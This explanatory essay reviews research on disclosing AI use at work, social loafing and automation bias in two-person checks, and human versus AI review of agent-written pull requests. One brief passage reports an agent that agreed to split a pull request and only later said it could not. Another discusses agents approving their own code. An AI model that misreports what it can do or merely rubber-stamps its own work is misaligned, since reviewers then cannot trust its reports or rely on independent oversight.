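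Engineers who use AI every day and share its output for technical work are therefore the people least likely to be judged harshly for writing "ChatGPT says". This prediction is less certain for colleagues, because nearly all the participants in these experiments judged strangers from a short description. Reif told Dolan that the penalty may be weaker between people who already know each other. It could also be stronger if they know that the sender's last two AI answers were wrong.

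At Microsoft, an author's job title affected competence ratings more clearly than AI use did. Participants rated the same author higher as a "Principal" than as a "Level 1" engineer by 0.178, compared with a difference of 0.034 for AI use on the same scale. They left about as many comments for both titles, so there is no sign that a senior title made them review less. The result is still a reason to worry about unmarked AI answers, because colleagues may find a wrong diagnosis more credible when a principal engineer pastes it.

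### When the answer makes work for someone else

Most of these experiments held the quality of the work constant, but colleagues react to the quality and the AI use together. Workslop is AI-generated work that looks finished but does not advance the task, so the recipient has to repair it. BetterUp, which sells coaching and a workplace platform, and Stanford's Social Media Lab surveyed US desk workers about it in September 2025. According to BetterUp's *The hidden cost of AI "workslop"*, 40% believed they had received some in the past month. Of those who had, 42% saw the sender as less trustworthy, about half saw the sender as less creative, capable and reliable, and nearly a third were less willing to work with that person again.

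BetterUp's pages give different sample sizes. *Workslop is the new busywork* gives 1,150, while the main text of the other page, which also recommends the company's platform as a remedy, gives 1,004. A more serious problem is that recipients were guessing that the work came from an AI, and the smart-reply experiment suggests that such guesses are poor. Workslop is also bad work by definition. Recipients would presumably have thought less of a colleague who had written the same muddle by hand, but BetterUp did not ask about that. The 42% therefore measures how people react to bad work that they blame on AI, rather than what a sender loses by using AI.

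*Shopify CEO says employees' 'slop grenades' are making more work for everyone else* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports a repeat of the survey with 962 workers. This time 38% said they had received workslop, and 36% of those wanted to avoid working with the sender again. A larger share of workers, 52.7%, admitted to sending it. If each sender reached at least one colleague, we would expect at least as many recipients as senders, so some recipients may not have recognised what they got. The two questions may also have covered different periods, or senders may judge their own work more strictly than their colleagues do.

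A company can expect its staff to use AI and still have this problem. Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, told employees in 2025 that using AI was "a baseline expectation". Osmonbekov reports that in September 2026 Lütke complained on a podcast about the "slop grenades" employees toss at each other, meaning emails and code that the sender has not properly read and colleagues have to review. He argued that AI should help someone condense an email, not inflate it into "a big missive". This is one executive's complaint, not a measurement, but it suggests why the Microsoft result and the workslop surveys can both be right. Colleagues may accept the use of AI but still resent having to review work that the sender has not properly read.

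A poor opinion of the sender becomes a problem for error checking if colleagues stop helping. Wu and Jiao (2026), in *How Employee–AI Collaboration Influences Coworkers' Helping Behaviour*, surveyed 375 coworkers in two waves and then ran a scenario experiment. The more people thought a colleague worked with AI, the less they helped that colleague. They suspected the colleague of being lazy and, more importantly, of trying to avoid responsibility. Both suspicions were stronger when the person's work and the AI's were too closely connected to tell apart easily. *AI-Induced Social Erosion* (2026) cites related research by the software company Atlassian, which found that employees were less willing to recommend a colleague for a project if that colleague disclosed using AI, even for work of the same quality.

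An engineer who writes "ChatGPT says the connection limit is the cause" can easily seem to be avoiding responsibility, because they can blame ChatGPT if the diagnosis is wrong. A colleague who takes it that way may not want to list the open connections for them. Wu and Jiao expect less suspicion where the team accepts AI use and responsibilities are clear. That is another reason for the engineer to state what they asked and checked, although nobody has tested how such a message affects the sender's reputation.

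### Is it worse to be found out?

Senders who leave ChatGPT out of a message to protect their reputation risk being found out. In the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less*, Schilke and Reimann warn that being found out erodes trust even more than disclosing AI use does. Schilke told Ober that trust suffers most when a third party exposes the sender, for instance someone with an AI detector.

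Even if a sender loses more trust when colleagues discover hidden AI use than when the sender discloses it, hiding it may still be the safer choice. Let *d* be the trust lost through disclosure, *e* the trust lost through exposure and *p* the chance of exposure. A sender who hides AI use loses *pe* on average, which is less than *d* as long as *p* is less than *d*/*e*. If exposure loses one and a half times as much trust as disclosure, a sender who cares only about their own reputation does better by hiding until the chance of exposure reaches two thirds. The chance is seldom that high for a single pasted message.

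The risk of being found out grows with each message, though. If each message has a 5% chance of revealing that the sender used AI, the chance that at least one has done so passes two thirds at the 22nd message. Someone who discloses from the start may be penalized only once, since colleagues then know how that person works. The factor of one and a half and the 5% are made-up figures, and a team would struggle to estimate either.

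Hiding AI use can also hurt people when nobody finds out, because colleagues may suspect it anyway. Niszczota and Grützner let some of the emoji counters report their own AI use, while for others the deciders saw the true figure. People who reported using no AI lost more of their bonus than people whose records showed no use, evidently because the deciders did not quite believe them. But people who reported heavy use lost less than those whose records showed heavy use.

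This second result, in which owning up seems to have softened the punishment, does not test Schilke and Reimann's claim that being exposed harms people more than disclosing their AI use. The people with a visible record had known from the beginning that others would see it, so the deciders could not have been punishing them for concealment. The claim therefore still rests on Schilke and Reimann's own experiments, in which the participants had no shared history with the person they judged. It is plausible for a team of engineers, and the difference may be larger there, because people who discover one hidden AI answer may wonder about all the earlier ones. The size of the difference in such a team is unknown.

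Where disclosing AI use carries no penalty, as seems to have been the case at Microsoft, *d* is zero and the sender gains nothing by hiding it, whatever the risk of discovery. This gives managers a better argument for making AI use ordinary than any appeal to honesty. If a team punishes people for citing ChatGPT, they will keep passing on its answers but cite it less often.

### The manners that workers have proposed

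*Stop Sloppypasta* gives the fullest etiquette for AI answers. It uses "sloppypasta" to mean AI text that someone pastes to others without reading it, refining it or being asked for it. In one example, which resembles the outage message, a worker asks why fewer people have opened the company's emails since the subject line changed. A colleague replies with "ChatGPT says" and a long list of general causes that doesn't mention the change. In another example, someone presents a five-page AI report on competitors as their own research, so nobody knows to check it.

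The page recommends that senders read the answer, verify it, cut it down to what matters and disclose how AI helped. It also recommends sharing AI output only when someone has asked for it, and as a link, so that it does not bury the conversation. It quotes the programmer Simon Willison, who refuses to publish anything that takes longer to read than it took to write. Martsinovich has a stricter rule about who owns the words, under which people may relay AI output only if they adopt it as their own or the recipient has explicitly agreed to receive it.

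These are opinions about courtesy, and the evidence doesn't support all of them equally. *Stop Sloppypasta* says that disclosure restores trust, but participants in Schilke and Reimann's experiments trusted people less after they disclosed AI use, even when the disclosure mentioned human review. Waiting until someone asks would keep long pasted answers out of many channels, but it could also keep a correct diagnosis from the people handling an outage. Willison's rule restores the old balance between the effort of writing and the effort of reading, which is useful for reports and long emails. It does little for a one-line claim, because the recipient's effort goes into checking it.

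The original outage message passes nearly all of these tests. It is eight words long, it names ChatGPT, the engineer has presumably read it, and people in an outage channel are asking for a diagnosis. Following the advice to verify would have prevented it. So would following Martsinovich's rule, unless the channel had agreed to receive AI answers, but the engineer could have complied with that rule by adopting the diagnosis and deleting "ChatGPT says". Colleagues would then have known whom to blame for the wrong diagnosis, but nobody would have listed the open connections.

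## Why a second person may not add a second check

Six people can read the message about the connection limit, and all of them may miss that the diagnosis is wrong. Many safety procedures rest on the assumption that at least one person will notice such an error. In *Check Mate*, a paper on high-hazard industries, Watson and Sides observe that companies often rely on two-person or independent checks, and that confidence in these checks persists despite a lack of evidence.

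The assumption that a second person adds a second check comes from simple arithmetic. Suppose a careful checker catches 60% of errors and misses 40%. If a second checker is equally careful and misses errors independently of the first, both will miss only 16% of errors (0.4 × 0.4). A third such checker would reduce that to about 6%.

People may check less carefully when someone else is checking too. If two people each relax and catch only 35% of errors, together they miss about 42% (0.65 × 0.65), slightly more than the 40% one careful person would miss. They match the careful person if each catches about 37%, since 0.63 × 0.63 is about 0.4. So people have to relax a great deal before a second checker adds nothing, and even more in a larger group. Six people would match one careful person if each caught about 14% of errors.

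People often miss the same errors, but these figures assume that their misses are independent. Suppose half of all errors are easy and half are hard, and each person catches 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones, which still averages 60%. Two such people both miss 1% of the easy errors and 49% of the hard ones, or 25% overall instead of 16%, even if neither has relaxed or spoken to the other. If each person misses a share *m* of the errors and the correlation between their misses is *r*, both miss *m*² + *rm*(1 − *m*). If moderate relaxing raises *m* to 0.5 and moderate overlap puts *r* at 0.6, the pair misses 40%, the same as one person who hasn't relaxed.

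The wrong diagnosis in the outage is hard to catch for anyone who only reads the log. All six people could read the log and miss the lock, but one person who listed the open connections would see it.

### Why people do less when others share the work

In *Many Hands Make Light the Work*, which reports classic experiments on social loafing, Latane, Williams and Harkins (1979) set out to explain Max Ringelmann's earlier finding that eight men pulling a rope together managed less than four times the force of one. Part of that loss could have come from poor coordination, because the men may not have pulled at the same moment. To separate poor coordination from reduced effort, the researchers blindfolded groups of six students and asked them to shout as loudly as they could. The students wore headphones that played a recording of other people shouting, so they couldn't tell who else was taking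 part.

On some trials, a student shouted alone but believed that others were shouting too. He produced 82% as much sound pressure as when he knew he was alone if he thought one other person was shouting, and 74% if he thought five were. Poor coordination can't explain that drop, since nobody else was shouting.

Latané and colleagues suggest that people in a group may put in less effort because they expect others to do the same, or because their effort earns them less. If *n* people share the credit for a joint result equally, each gets back only 1/*n* of what their own effort adds, and nobody can blame a particular person for slacking. Checking earns even less in a chat channel, because an engineer who spends five minutes confirming a diagnosis has no new result to show, and colleagues can't tell who checked.

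People also loaf on mental tasks, which are closer to reading an error log than shouting is. Latane and colleagues cite an experiment in which people said they put less thought into evaluating poems and editorials when they were among other anonymous evaluators. In an experiment by Harkins and Szymanski, people watching a screen for brief flashes made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone.

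*Lean back or lean in?* (2023) summarises a 1993 meta-analysis by Karau and Williams, which found that people loaf more when nobody can evaluate their individual contribution, when the task seems unimportant, when a coworker performs well and when their own work duplicates someone else's. An outage is important to everyone, which should reduce loafing, but the other three conditions are all likely in the channel, particularly if colleagues regard either ChatGPT or the engineer who quoted it as reliable.

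### Two-person crews with an automated aid

Psychologists working with NASA tested whether a second person protects a crew against a machine's mistakes. Skitka's *Automation*, the final report on that research, begins with the machine's effect on people working alone. In the first experiment, 80 students flew simulated flights on a computer, using a joystick to track a target while they watched four gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and gave instructions for responding. The researchers warned these students that the aid could be wrong and told them that the gauges and map were always accurate.

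The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students who had no aid. When the aid gave six wrong instructions, students who had the aid followed an average of 3.92 of them, although the correct information was on the same screen.

Students with the aid responded correctly to more of the 100 events overall than students without it (88.67 against 83.68), so taking it away would not have improved overall performance. But those who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility tended to make more errors of both kinds, which suggests that someone working alone with a machine can put in less effort, much as people do in groups.

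For the second experiment, Skitka's group divided 144 students into 48 two-person crews and 48 people working alone. In the pairs, the pilot handled the joystick and pressed all the buttons. Both members were responsible for monitoring the instruments, and the co-pilot also had a sheet of multiplication problems to simulate the role's other duties. The aid again missed six events and gave six wrong instructions.

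On average, crews made 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors out of a possible six of each, and having a second person made no detectable difference to either. Skitka et al. (2000) published the same conclusion in a journal article, *Automation bias and errors*. If these averages are fair estimates for someone working alone, two equally attentive people with independent misses should have made only about 0.6 omission errors and 1.8 commission errors. With 96 crews, the experiment could have missed a small benefit from the second person, but it would probably have detected one this large.

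The co-pilots were doing multiplication at the same time and could act only through the pilot, so the result is weaker evidence of loafing. Busy people may miss things however hard they try. These conditions may also make the crews more like a real team, in which the people reading an outage channel have their own work to do.

The experiment also tested three kinds of training. The researchers told one group of students that they could verify the aid's instructions against the instruments, and told a second group that they must. A third group also had to verify, and learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half the crews saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction.

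| Training | Average commission errors (out of 6) |
|---|---|
| "You can verify" | 3.84 |
| "You must verify" | 3.31 |
| Explanation of both kinds of error | 2.59 |

Only the explanation had a reliable effect, and the "Verify" prompt made no difference. The explanation reduced commission errors by about a third compared with the ordinary training, though crews who received it still followed 43% of the wrong instructions.

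None of the training reduced omission errors. A likely reason is that people can check a wrong instruction, but they have nothing to check when the machine fails to mention an event. Similarly, in the outage channel, a team that has learned about automation bias might double-check "ChatGPT says the connection limit is the cause", but nothing in the message would prompt anyone to look for a stalled update.

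### Does accountability restore the second check?

If people loaf because nobody can see what each of them did, telling them that their individual work will be evaluated should help. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018) tested this. Participants did several tasks at once, including cross-checking an automated system. Some checked alone and others shared the checking with a partner. Among those with a partner, some believed that the researchers would evaluate only the team, while the rest expected feedback on their own performance.

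People who shared the task and expected no individual feedback made fewer cross-checks and found 25% fewer of the system's failures than people working alone. Even when Cymek combined what both partners had found, the pair did no better than one person. Those who expected individual feedback checked about as much as people working alone, and their teams found more failures than one person did. *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, from the same university, similarly reported that expecting feedback reduced loafing.

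A 25% drop in each person's detection rate does not always cancel the second person's contribution. If someone working alone catches a share *p* of the failures, two people who each catch 0.75*p* and miss failures independently will together catch 1.5*p* − 0.5625*p*². That is more than *p* unless *p* is at least 89%. So either the solo participants caught nearly everything, or the partners tended to miss the same failures. If they missed the same failures, feedback could have helped in part by getting people to check at different moments.

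Professional pilots responded differently to accountability. Mosier, Skitka and Heers had pilots of computerised aircraft fly simulated flights in which they could make both kinds of error. Making some of them accountable for their performance had no significant effect. But when the researchers compared the pilots afterwards, those who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation against other instruments and less likely to make errors.

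This second finding doesn't establish that feeling accountable makes people check more, because the researchers did not assign pilots to feel accountable. Conscientious people may both feel more responsible and check more. If so, a manager can't produce the same behaviour by announcing that everyone is accountable. Pilots may also have felt so responsible for safety before the experiment that the researchers' instructions could add little.

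Students may have more room to improve. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 undergraduates searched for targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Those with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but the difference disappeared among participants who were accountable for their performance. Together with Cymek's experiment, this suggests that accountability works best when people expect someone to look at their individual work. Telling a whole channel that it is responsible for checking AI answers doesn't create that expectation.

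Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots sometimes remembered cues that had never appeared when explaining how they had reached a decision. An engineer who says "I looked at the connections and they were fine" may therefore be honestly mistaken. A team that wants to hold people accountable for a check does better to ask for the check's output, which in the outage would be the list of connections.

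### Checking after someone else

Two people in a cockpit watch the same instruments at the same time, but a reviewer usually starts from what someone else has already done. Conte and Jacobs (1997), in *Redundant systems influences on performance*, argue that people in such a chain adjust their effort to how reliable they think the other links are, so adding links does not make a system proportionally safer.

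In Cymek and Manzey's experiment in *Lean back or lean in?*, two people checked the quality of chemical products one after the other. Second checkers who saw that the first person made almost no errors checked less and less often, and they missed more of the remaining defects than people who worked alone.

*Lean back or lean in?* then replaces the first person with a robot. Cymek and two colleagues had 42 students inspect 320 images of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and soldering faults. Some worked alone. The others double-checked boards on which an industrial robot arm appeared to have already marked the defects, though the researchers had prepared the marks. The marks were perfect for the first 240 images but missed five of the 24 defects in the last 80.

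Students working alone found 4.23 of those five on average, and students working after the robot found 3.30. Yet the second group did not appear to be trying less. The images were blurred until a student moved the mouse over them, so the researchers could record how much of each board a student uncovered and for how long. Both groups uncovered about 90% of each board. Their time per image fell from around 19 seconds at the start to around 11 seconds later in the task, with no significant difference between the groups. Students in both groups said they had put in a lot of effort and felt responsible for the task.

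The researchers suggest that the students who followed the robot looked at the defects without properly taking them in. They compare this with an earlier study in which people opened all the information they needed to detect a machine's error, missed it, and afterwards had no idea what the information had been. If this explanation is right, the fact that a colleague opened a file or scrolled through a change is only weak evidence that they checked it.

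The experiment is small, however, and the difference is barely statistically significant, apparently because the researchers tested for an effect in only one direction. Their formal comparison of effort also left out the last 80 images, so it doesn't rule out that the robot group searched a little less when the robot missed defects.

It is also uncertain whether the cause was social. Students who worked alone had found defects throughout, while those who followed the robot had seen 240 images in which every defect was already marked. The low-prevalence effect, which makes baggage screeners miss rare targets, could therefore explain much of the result. Plain software that drew the same marks might have had the same effect, but the experiment did not test this. The distinction may not matter much for a team, since a colleague whose AI answers have been right for months gives the others both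 someone to rely on and few errors to find.

The less attentive second check was still worth having. In the last 80 images, the robot marked 19 of the 24 defects, and the students who followed it found another 3.3 on average. If they left its correct marks in place, the robot and student together found 22.3 defects, or 93%. Students working alone found about 80% over the whole experiment. An equally attentive second checker would have found one more defect. A second check does harm only when it leads someone to take less care earlier.

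Later studies use different tasks, so they extend this work without replicating it. *Idle Minds* (2025) found that the effect of AI on loafing depended on how present the AI seemed and how confident people were in their own knowledge. *Generative AI as a Teammate* (Matussek, Wendland and Hendriks, 2026) studied 28 people who brainstormed and evaluated ideas in seven text-based groups, and concluded that AI does not necessarily make people disengage. *Data for "The Teammate Trap"* (Nosratabadi, 2026) provides data from a larger experiment in which 400 people screened investments with an AI that the instructions described as either a tool or a teammate. *Lean back or lean in?* also describes an earlier experiment in which people filled gift bags with cotton balls alongside a robot, with no drop in performance. Working with a machine can therefore lead people to loaf in some tasks, but it does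 not always do so.

The circuit-board researchers told Robohub, in *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks*, that motivation tends to drop much more in long, routine shifts with little feedback, but that this still needs to be tested with skilled workers in real workplaces. Hospitals offer some evidence from such workers, because many require a second nurse to check certain medicines. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, cites observations by Westbrook and colleagues in which nurses carried out more than 90% of the required double checks, but only about 1% of the checks were fully independent. In most of the others, the second nurse already knew the first nurse's conclusion, and these "primed" checks did not significantly reduce medication errors.

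*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, an observational study of children's wards, describes the second signature as "performative at best". Nurses lacked the time and staff for independent checks, and some thought them pointless for familiar drugs. One said of an unchanged dose, "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". Similar reasoning would lead an engineer to approve a colleague's tenth AI answer without checking it because the previous nine were good.

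The review recommends that the second nurse compare the prepared dose with the original order before looking at the first nurse's check. Telling colleagues what the sender asked and checked makes this kind of independence harder, because knowing the sender's conclusion may prime them to agree with it. Everyone in the outage channel has already read the diagnosis, so none of them can check it fully independently. A colleague can still use the message to see which check is missing, and then look at the database itself instead of rereading the engineer's reasoning.

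### From cockpits to chat threads and code reviews

The greatest danger in a chat thread is that recipients will check a pasted AI answer less carefully because they assume the sender checked it, when the sender has not. None of these experiments created that situation. In all of them, the machine or person who came first had a good record or at least appeared to have done the work. With the earlier figures, a colleague who knows that nobody has checked the answer misses 40% of errors. A colleague who assumes the sender checked it, and whose catch rate drops to 35% as a result, misses 65%, and no earlier check has caught any of them.

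The cockpit tasks differ from an outage in how easily people can check the facts. Skitka's students had reliable gauges in front of them but only ten seconds to react before a gauge returned to normal. Engineers have minutes, which should help, but they must run a query to see the lock. Loafing could be worse when a check takes a deliberate step rather than a glance. However, the query is more likely to settle the matter, because a list of connections all waiting for the same table is hard to overlook.

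Teams also have an advantage over pairs of students who meet for an hour, because team members know different things and people loaf less when nobody else can contribute what they can. If one of the six people in the channel is the database specialist, asking that person directly is likely to get more checking than messaging everyone. The specialist would also probably look somewhere the others wouldn't, so they would be less likely to all miss the same errors.

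Code review is less anonymous than a chat channel because each approval carries a name. In Cymek's experiment, the team advantage returned when participants expected feedback on how many failures they had found. A named approval meets only part of that condition, because it shows who agreed to a change but not what they checked. If a team requires two approvals, each reviewer can still rely on the other or on the automated tests, and a lapse may stay hidden until the change fails. A third approval from someone who reads the same explanation of the change might add very little. Asking each reviewer to post the result of a different check would make their contributions visible and distinct.

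## Who checks AI work in software teams

Software teams have two advantages over the pilots and circuit-board inspectors in those experiments. Anyone can run code to see whether it works, and most teams already require a second person to review each change. In *A Roadmap for Modern Code Review*, a survey of research from 2013 to 2025, Yang, Gao and colleagues cite evidence that unreviewed changes are twice as likely to introduce defects as reviewed ones. Review may not explain the whole difference, since teams don't choose at random which changes to review. Still, the difference is a reason to ask who runs and reviews code written by an AI system.

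### Students run fewer tests in teams

*Less Deliberate in Teams* (Nizamani, Nizamani and colleagues, 2026) followed 96 students through a semester of a university data analytics course. The students alternated between three homework assignments done alone and three project stages done in fixed teams, so fatigue late in the semester can't easily explain a difference between individual and team work. After each assignment, students reported whether they had used an AI system and how they had checked its output.

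Among students who used AI, the share who ran tests, the kind of check most likely to expose an error, fell from 59.5% in individual work to 20.5% in teams. The share who did no checking rose from 3.7% to 8.1%. Most students in teams still checked the output, usually by reasoning through it by hand.

The researchers also give pooled figures, in which testing falls from 33.2% to 13.8%. These are less informative because they include students who had not used AI and so had nothing to check. On the first team task, 54 of the 92 respondents were in this group. The figures are also percentages of all the methods students ticked, rather than of students, and each student could tick several. On the individual assignments, an average of 54.6% of respondents ran tests, but tests accounted for 33.2% of the ticks.

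For the same reason, it is hard to tell whether students reasoned through the output as often in teams as they did alone. Manual reasoning made up about 42% of the ticks in both settings, which the researchers interpret as stability. But if students had only stopped testing and had kept reasoning, reasoning's share should have risen. Either the non-users' "did not verify" answers lowered that share, or fewer students were reasoning through the output as well.

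The first team task is the most obvious confound. Teams only had to choose a topic, write research questions and find data, so they had no code to test. Of the 38 students who used AI for it, five ran tests and eight checked nothing. Subtracting them leaves about 147 reports of AI use from the two later team tasks, which did involve coding:

| Students who used AI | Individual work | All team tasks | Team tasks with coding |
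|---|---|---|---|
| Ran tests | 59.5% | 20.5% | about 22% |
| Did no checking | 3.7% | 8.1% | about 5% |

Without the planning task, the rise in non-checking nearly disappears, and the remainder could easily be chance, but the fall in testing hardly changes. That fall also can't be due to careful students giving up AI when they joined a team, because nearly as many students used AI for the later team tasks as for homework.

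The later team tasks still differed from the homework. In the homework, students applied a named method, such as clustering, to a given dataset. The final team task included a written report and a class presentation, and a student who used AI to draft slides had no code to run as a check. The researchers consider the coding in the homework and team tasks comparable in difficulty, but the survey covered how students had checked AI output in general, so its results can't separate checks of code from checks of prose.

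All the data are also self-reported. Nizamani and colleagues note that students may have exaggerated their checking, and suggest that the true fall could be larger. That follows only if students exaggerated more about team work than about homework. They could just as plausibly have exaggerated more about homework, since a student working alone cannot say that someone else did the checking.

Even if the fall is real, it doesn't show that the teams' code went untested. Students reported their own checks, and a team might sensibly leave the testing to one member. If four members of a team use AI and each has an independent 20.5% chance of running tests, at least one will do so in 60% of teams (1 − 0.795⁴), almost exactly the rate for students working alone. Whether that is enough depends on whether the tester runs everyone's code or only their own.

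The researchers suggest diffusion of responsibility as a possible cause, but did not ask students what they expected of their teammates. They cite work on software projects by Kharrufa and colleagues, in which students who generated code they did not understand made work harder for their teammates. Teams in those projects also wasted effort because they did not talk about their AI use. A team that hasn't discussed who uses AI is unlikely to have agreed on who tests the results.

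### Who reviews an agent's pull request

Professional and open-source developers leave better records than students do. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) studied pull requests on GitHub, a site where developers share and review code. They found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 pull requests that AI agents had written in fairly popular repositories.

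It would be a mistake to conclude that developers wave agents' work through. In repositories that also had human-authored pull requests in the data, only 29% of the agents' pull requests went without review, compared with 35% of the humans'. Elsewhere the figure for agents was 74%. How much review an agent's work gets therefore depends heavily on the project, and a fair comparison has to stay within the same repositories:

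| In repositories with both kinds of pull request | Agent-authored | Human-authored |
|---|---|---|
| Number of pull requests | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| No recorded review | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| At least one human reviewer | 30.1% | 30.8% |
| Only human reviewers, as a share of reviewed pull requests | 8.1% | 25.2% |
| Human comments that direct an agent | 25.9% | 1.6% |

Humans reviewed about three in ten pull requests, whether an agent or a person had written them. Based on the counts, an AI reviewer also took part in 81% of the agent-authored pull requests that had a human reviewer, compared with 46% of the human-authored ones. If people check less carefully after a machine has inspected something, as the circuit-board experiment suggests, this could happen more often when they review agents' work.

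About a quarter of human reviewers' comments on agents' work were instructions to an agent, such as to fix a formatting error or update a branch. Excluding these and commands to other automated tools, agent-written pull requests with a human reviewer averaged about 1.4 human comments, compared with 2.4 for those written by people.

That gap probably overstates the difference in checking. If a reviewer finds a bug in a colleague's code and writes "please fix the null check", the researchers' classifier labels the comment as human review. If the reviewer writes "@copilot fix the null check", the classifier labels it as an instruction to an agent, although the reviewer had to find the bug either way. The human review category also includes remarks that don't point out errors, such as "thanks" and "lgtm" (looks good to me).

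Duma and colleagues treated a pull request without comments as unreviewed, so they missed anyone who read the code carefully and approved it without commenting. They also did not control for the size or complexity of the changes. Still, more than half of the reviewed pull requests, whoever wrote them, had only AI reviewers, so a count of reviewed pull requests is a poor measure of how many a person has examined.

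*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* found that human reviewers' conversations ran 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code. Zhong and colleagues analysed 278,790 conversations about specific lines of code in 300 open-source projects. The increase might suggest closer checking, but it adds only about a fifth of a comment to the average of 1.76 per conversation when humans reviewed human-written code. The count also includes the agent's own replies, and agents readily reply. In one 16-turn conversation, a reviewer asked an agent to move some changes into a separate pull request. The agent agreed, and only later said that it could not create one.

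The content of the comments may matter more than their number. Questions about what the code was for, or why it was written that way, made up 31% of human reviewers' opening comments on human-written code but 17% on agent-generated code. Reviewers may have thought it pointless to ask an agent for its reasons, but such questions are how a reviewer learns that an author never looked at the open connections. The comparison is imperfect because a pull request from a human account may contain AI-written code.

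### Why review makes two people accountable

Accountability to colleagues gives reviewers one reason to ask those questions. Alami, Jensen and Ernst (2025), in *Accountability in Code Review*, interviewed 16 software engineers and then held four focus groups in which engineers reviewed code together. While writing code, participants felt accountable for it because of their personal standards, professional integrity, pride in good work and reputation. Once a colleague reviewed it, they described the responsibility as shared. One reviewer said that after approving a change, "I'm also on the line at that point, not just the author."

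Reviewers also had something to gain from finding a mistake. One participant liked to demonstrate knowledge by showing teammates that "they missed something and we found it". Authors wanted colleagues to think well of their code. Review can therefore improve checking by giving authors a reason to test before they submit and reviewers a reason to look for what the authors missed.

This is compatible with the research on social loafing, despite the apparent conflict, if people can share responsibility in different ways. A reviewer who expects to answer fully for a missed bug has almost as much reason to check as someone working alone, and much more than a reviewer who expects the author to take the blame or expects to split it with four other approvers. The engineers' accounts fit the first kind of reviewer, but they were self-reports, and the researchers did not count how many bugs anyone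 found.

In the second hour of each focus group, participants looked at a code review that ChatGPT had written. Several thought it was good, and one was impressed by its comments on security. But they did not feel that ChatGPT shared responsibility for the code. One said that if an AI reviews the code, "I'll be the only person responsible". They also missed their peers' approval, and said they would take ChatGPT's suggestions less seriously than a coworker's.

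These opinions date from early 2024, and some are now outdated. Participants complained that ChatGPT did not have access to the rest of the codebase, whereas current agents can inspect a whole repository. The objection about responsibility still applies to better models, because a team can't hold a model accountable for a bug it missed.

An AI reviewer could conceivably make engineers more careful because they have nobody to share the blame with. For *Engagement in Code Review*, Alami, Cassee and colleagues (2025) asked 20 engineers to submit code they had written. Two or three other participants reviewed most submissions, and ChatGPT reviewed them all. The researchers interviewed everyone, and interviewed 15 of them again a year later. With human reviewers, the engineers described code quality as the whole team's responsibility. Some also felt that they owed reviewers a constructive response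 in return for their time.

Engineers felt personally accountable when they used ChatGPT. One said they always cross-checked its feedback before acting on it. Another said that when relying on ChatGPT, there was "no one to blame but myself when things go wrong". This fits the student data, in which people working alone with an AI tested more than people in teams. It fits less well with Skitka's flight simulations, where students working alone followed most of the aid's wrong instructions.

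The engineers may have described what they think they should do. Their peer reviewers were also strangers, and the code wasn't about to go into a shared product. The safest conclusion is that an AI reviewer can find bugs, but authors remain fully responsible for their code and don't always act on that responsibility. In the survey of 239 practitioners discussed earlier, which *Who Pays the Review Cost?* also analyses, reviewers likewise wanted an identifiable person to look after the code after the team merged it.

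### When AI systems write and review the code

*AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) uses the term "closed-loop AI review" for cases in which one AI agent contributes code and one or more agents review it. The term describes only recorded activity, and a person may also have reviewed the same pull request.

An AI reviewer may be the same system that wrote the code. Zhong and colleagues found 928 conversations in which an agent reviewed agent-generated code, and in 94% of them the agent was reviewing its own work. Dorner, Thode and colleagues (2026) surveyed 100 developers at five companies for *Quo Vadis, Code Review?*. One developer predicted that using AI to both write and review code would fail because "the AI doesn't catch the mistake because it generated it".

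That developer's worry is an extreme case of two checkers missing the same errors. If an agent reviewing its own work misses every error it made while writing, the correlation between its writing errors and its review errors is 1, and the review adds nothing. The true correlation is probably lower, because a second pass can catch slips and the agent can run tests it skipped the first time. But a second pass over the same log is unlikely to correct a misunderstanding of the problem. An agent that blames the connection limit for the outage will probably approve its own proposal to raise the limit.

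*Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) suggests that projects require third-party approval for code written by agents, because letting the same entity write and merge a change may limit independent oversight. *The End of Code Review* (2026) instead proposes replacing human approval with a structured sign-off by agents, which would include test coverage thresholds, security scan results and a record of the agents' reasoning. Developers would specify what they want and step in when the agents are uncertain or the stakes are high.

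The proposal improves on how many teams work now because a scan result or test report shows what was checked, while a human approval may show only that someone clicked a button. Its weakness is the condition for calling in a human. In the outage, ChatGPT gave a wrong diagnosis without expressing doubt, so a rule based on the agents' uncertainty would not have triggered a human review. The stakes were high enough to justify calling someone in, but the person or agent deciding might not see a one-line change to a setting as high-stakes.

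Some of Dorner and colleagues' respondents expected AI to take over routine checks and leave people to judge the design. That would use human attention well if people knew which checks the AI had performed. One respondent thought developers might instead have to review both the code and the AI's review of it.

### When each person thinks the other has checked

Suppose an engineer asks an agent to fix a database outage, and the agent opens a pull request that raises the connection limit. The engineer glances at it and sends it to a colleague, trusting the colleague to catch any problem. The colleague sees a one-line change from a competent engineer and assumes the engineer has confirmed the cause. The automated tests pass because raising the limit doesn't break anything they check, and an AI reviewer reports no errors in the line. Once the colleague approves it, the pull request has an author,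 passing tests, an AI review and a human approval, but nobody has listed the open connections to confirm what caused the outage.

AI-written changes can go untested even when neither the author nor the reviewer is especially careless. Suppose authors test half of their AI-written changes before submitting them, and reviewers test half of the changes they receive. If they choose independently, a quarter of the changes go untested. But authors and reviewers are likely to be suspicious of the same things, such as long changes or unfamiliar code. If both test only the half that looks risky, nobody tests the other half, and errors in those routine-looking changes get through.

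None of the studies above measured how often the author and reviewer each wrongly rely on the other to have checked the work. This would be difficult to measure from repository records, because tests run on someone's own computer usually leave no trace there. A study would have to ask both people what they had checked and what they believed the other had checked, before either saw the other's answer.

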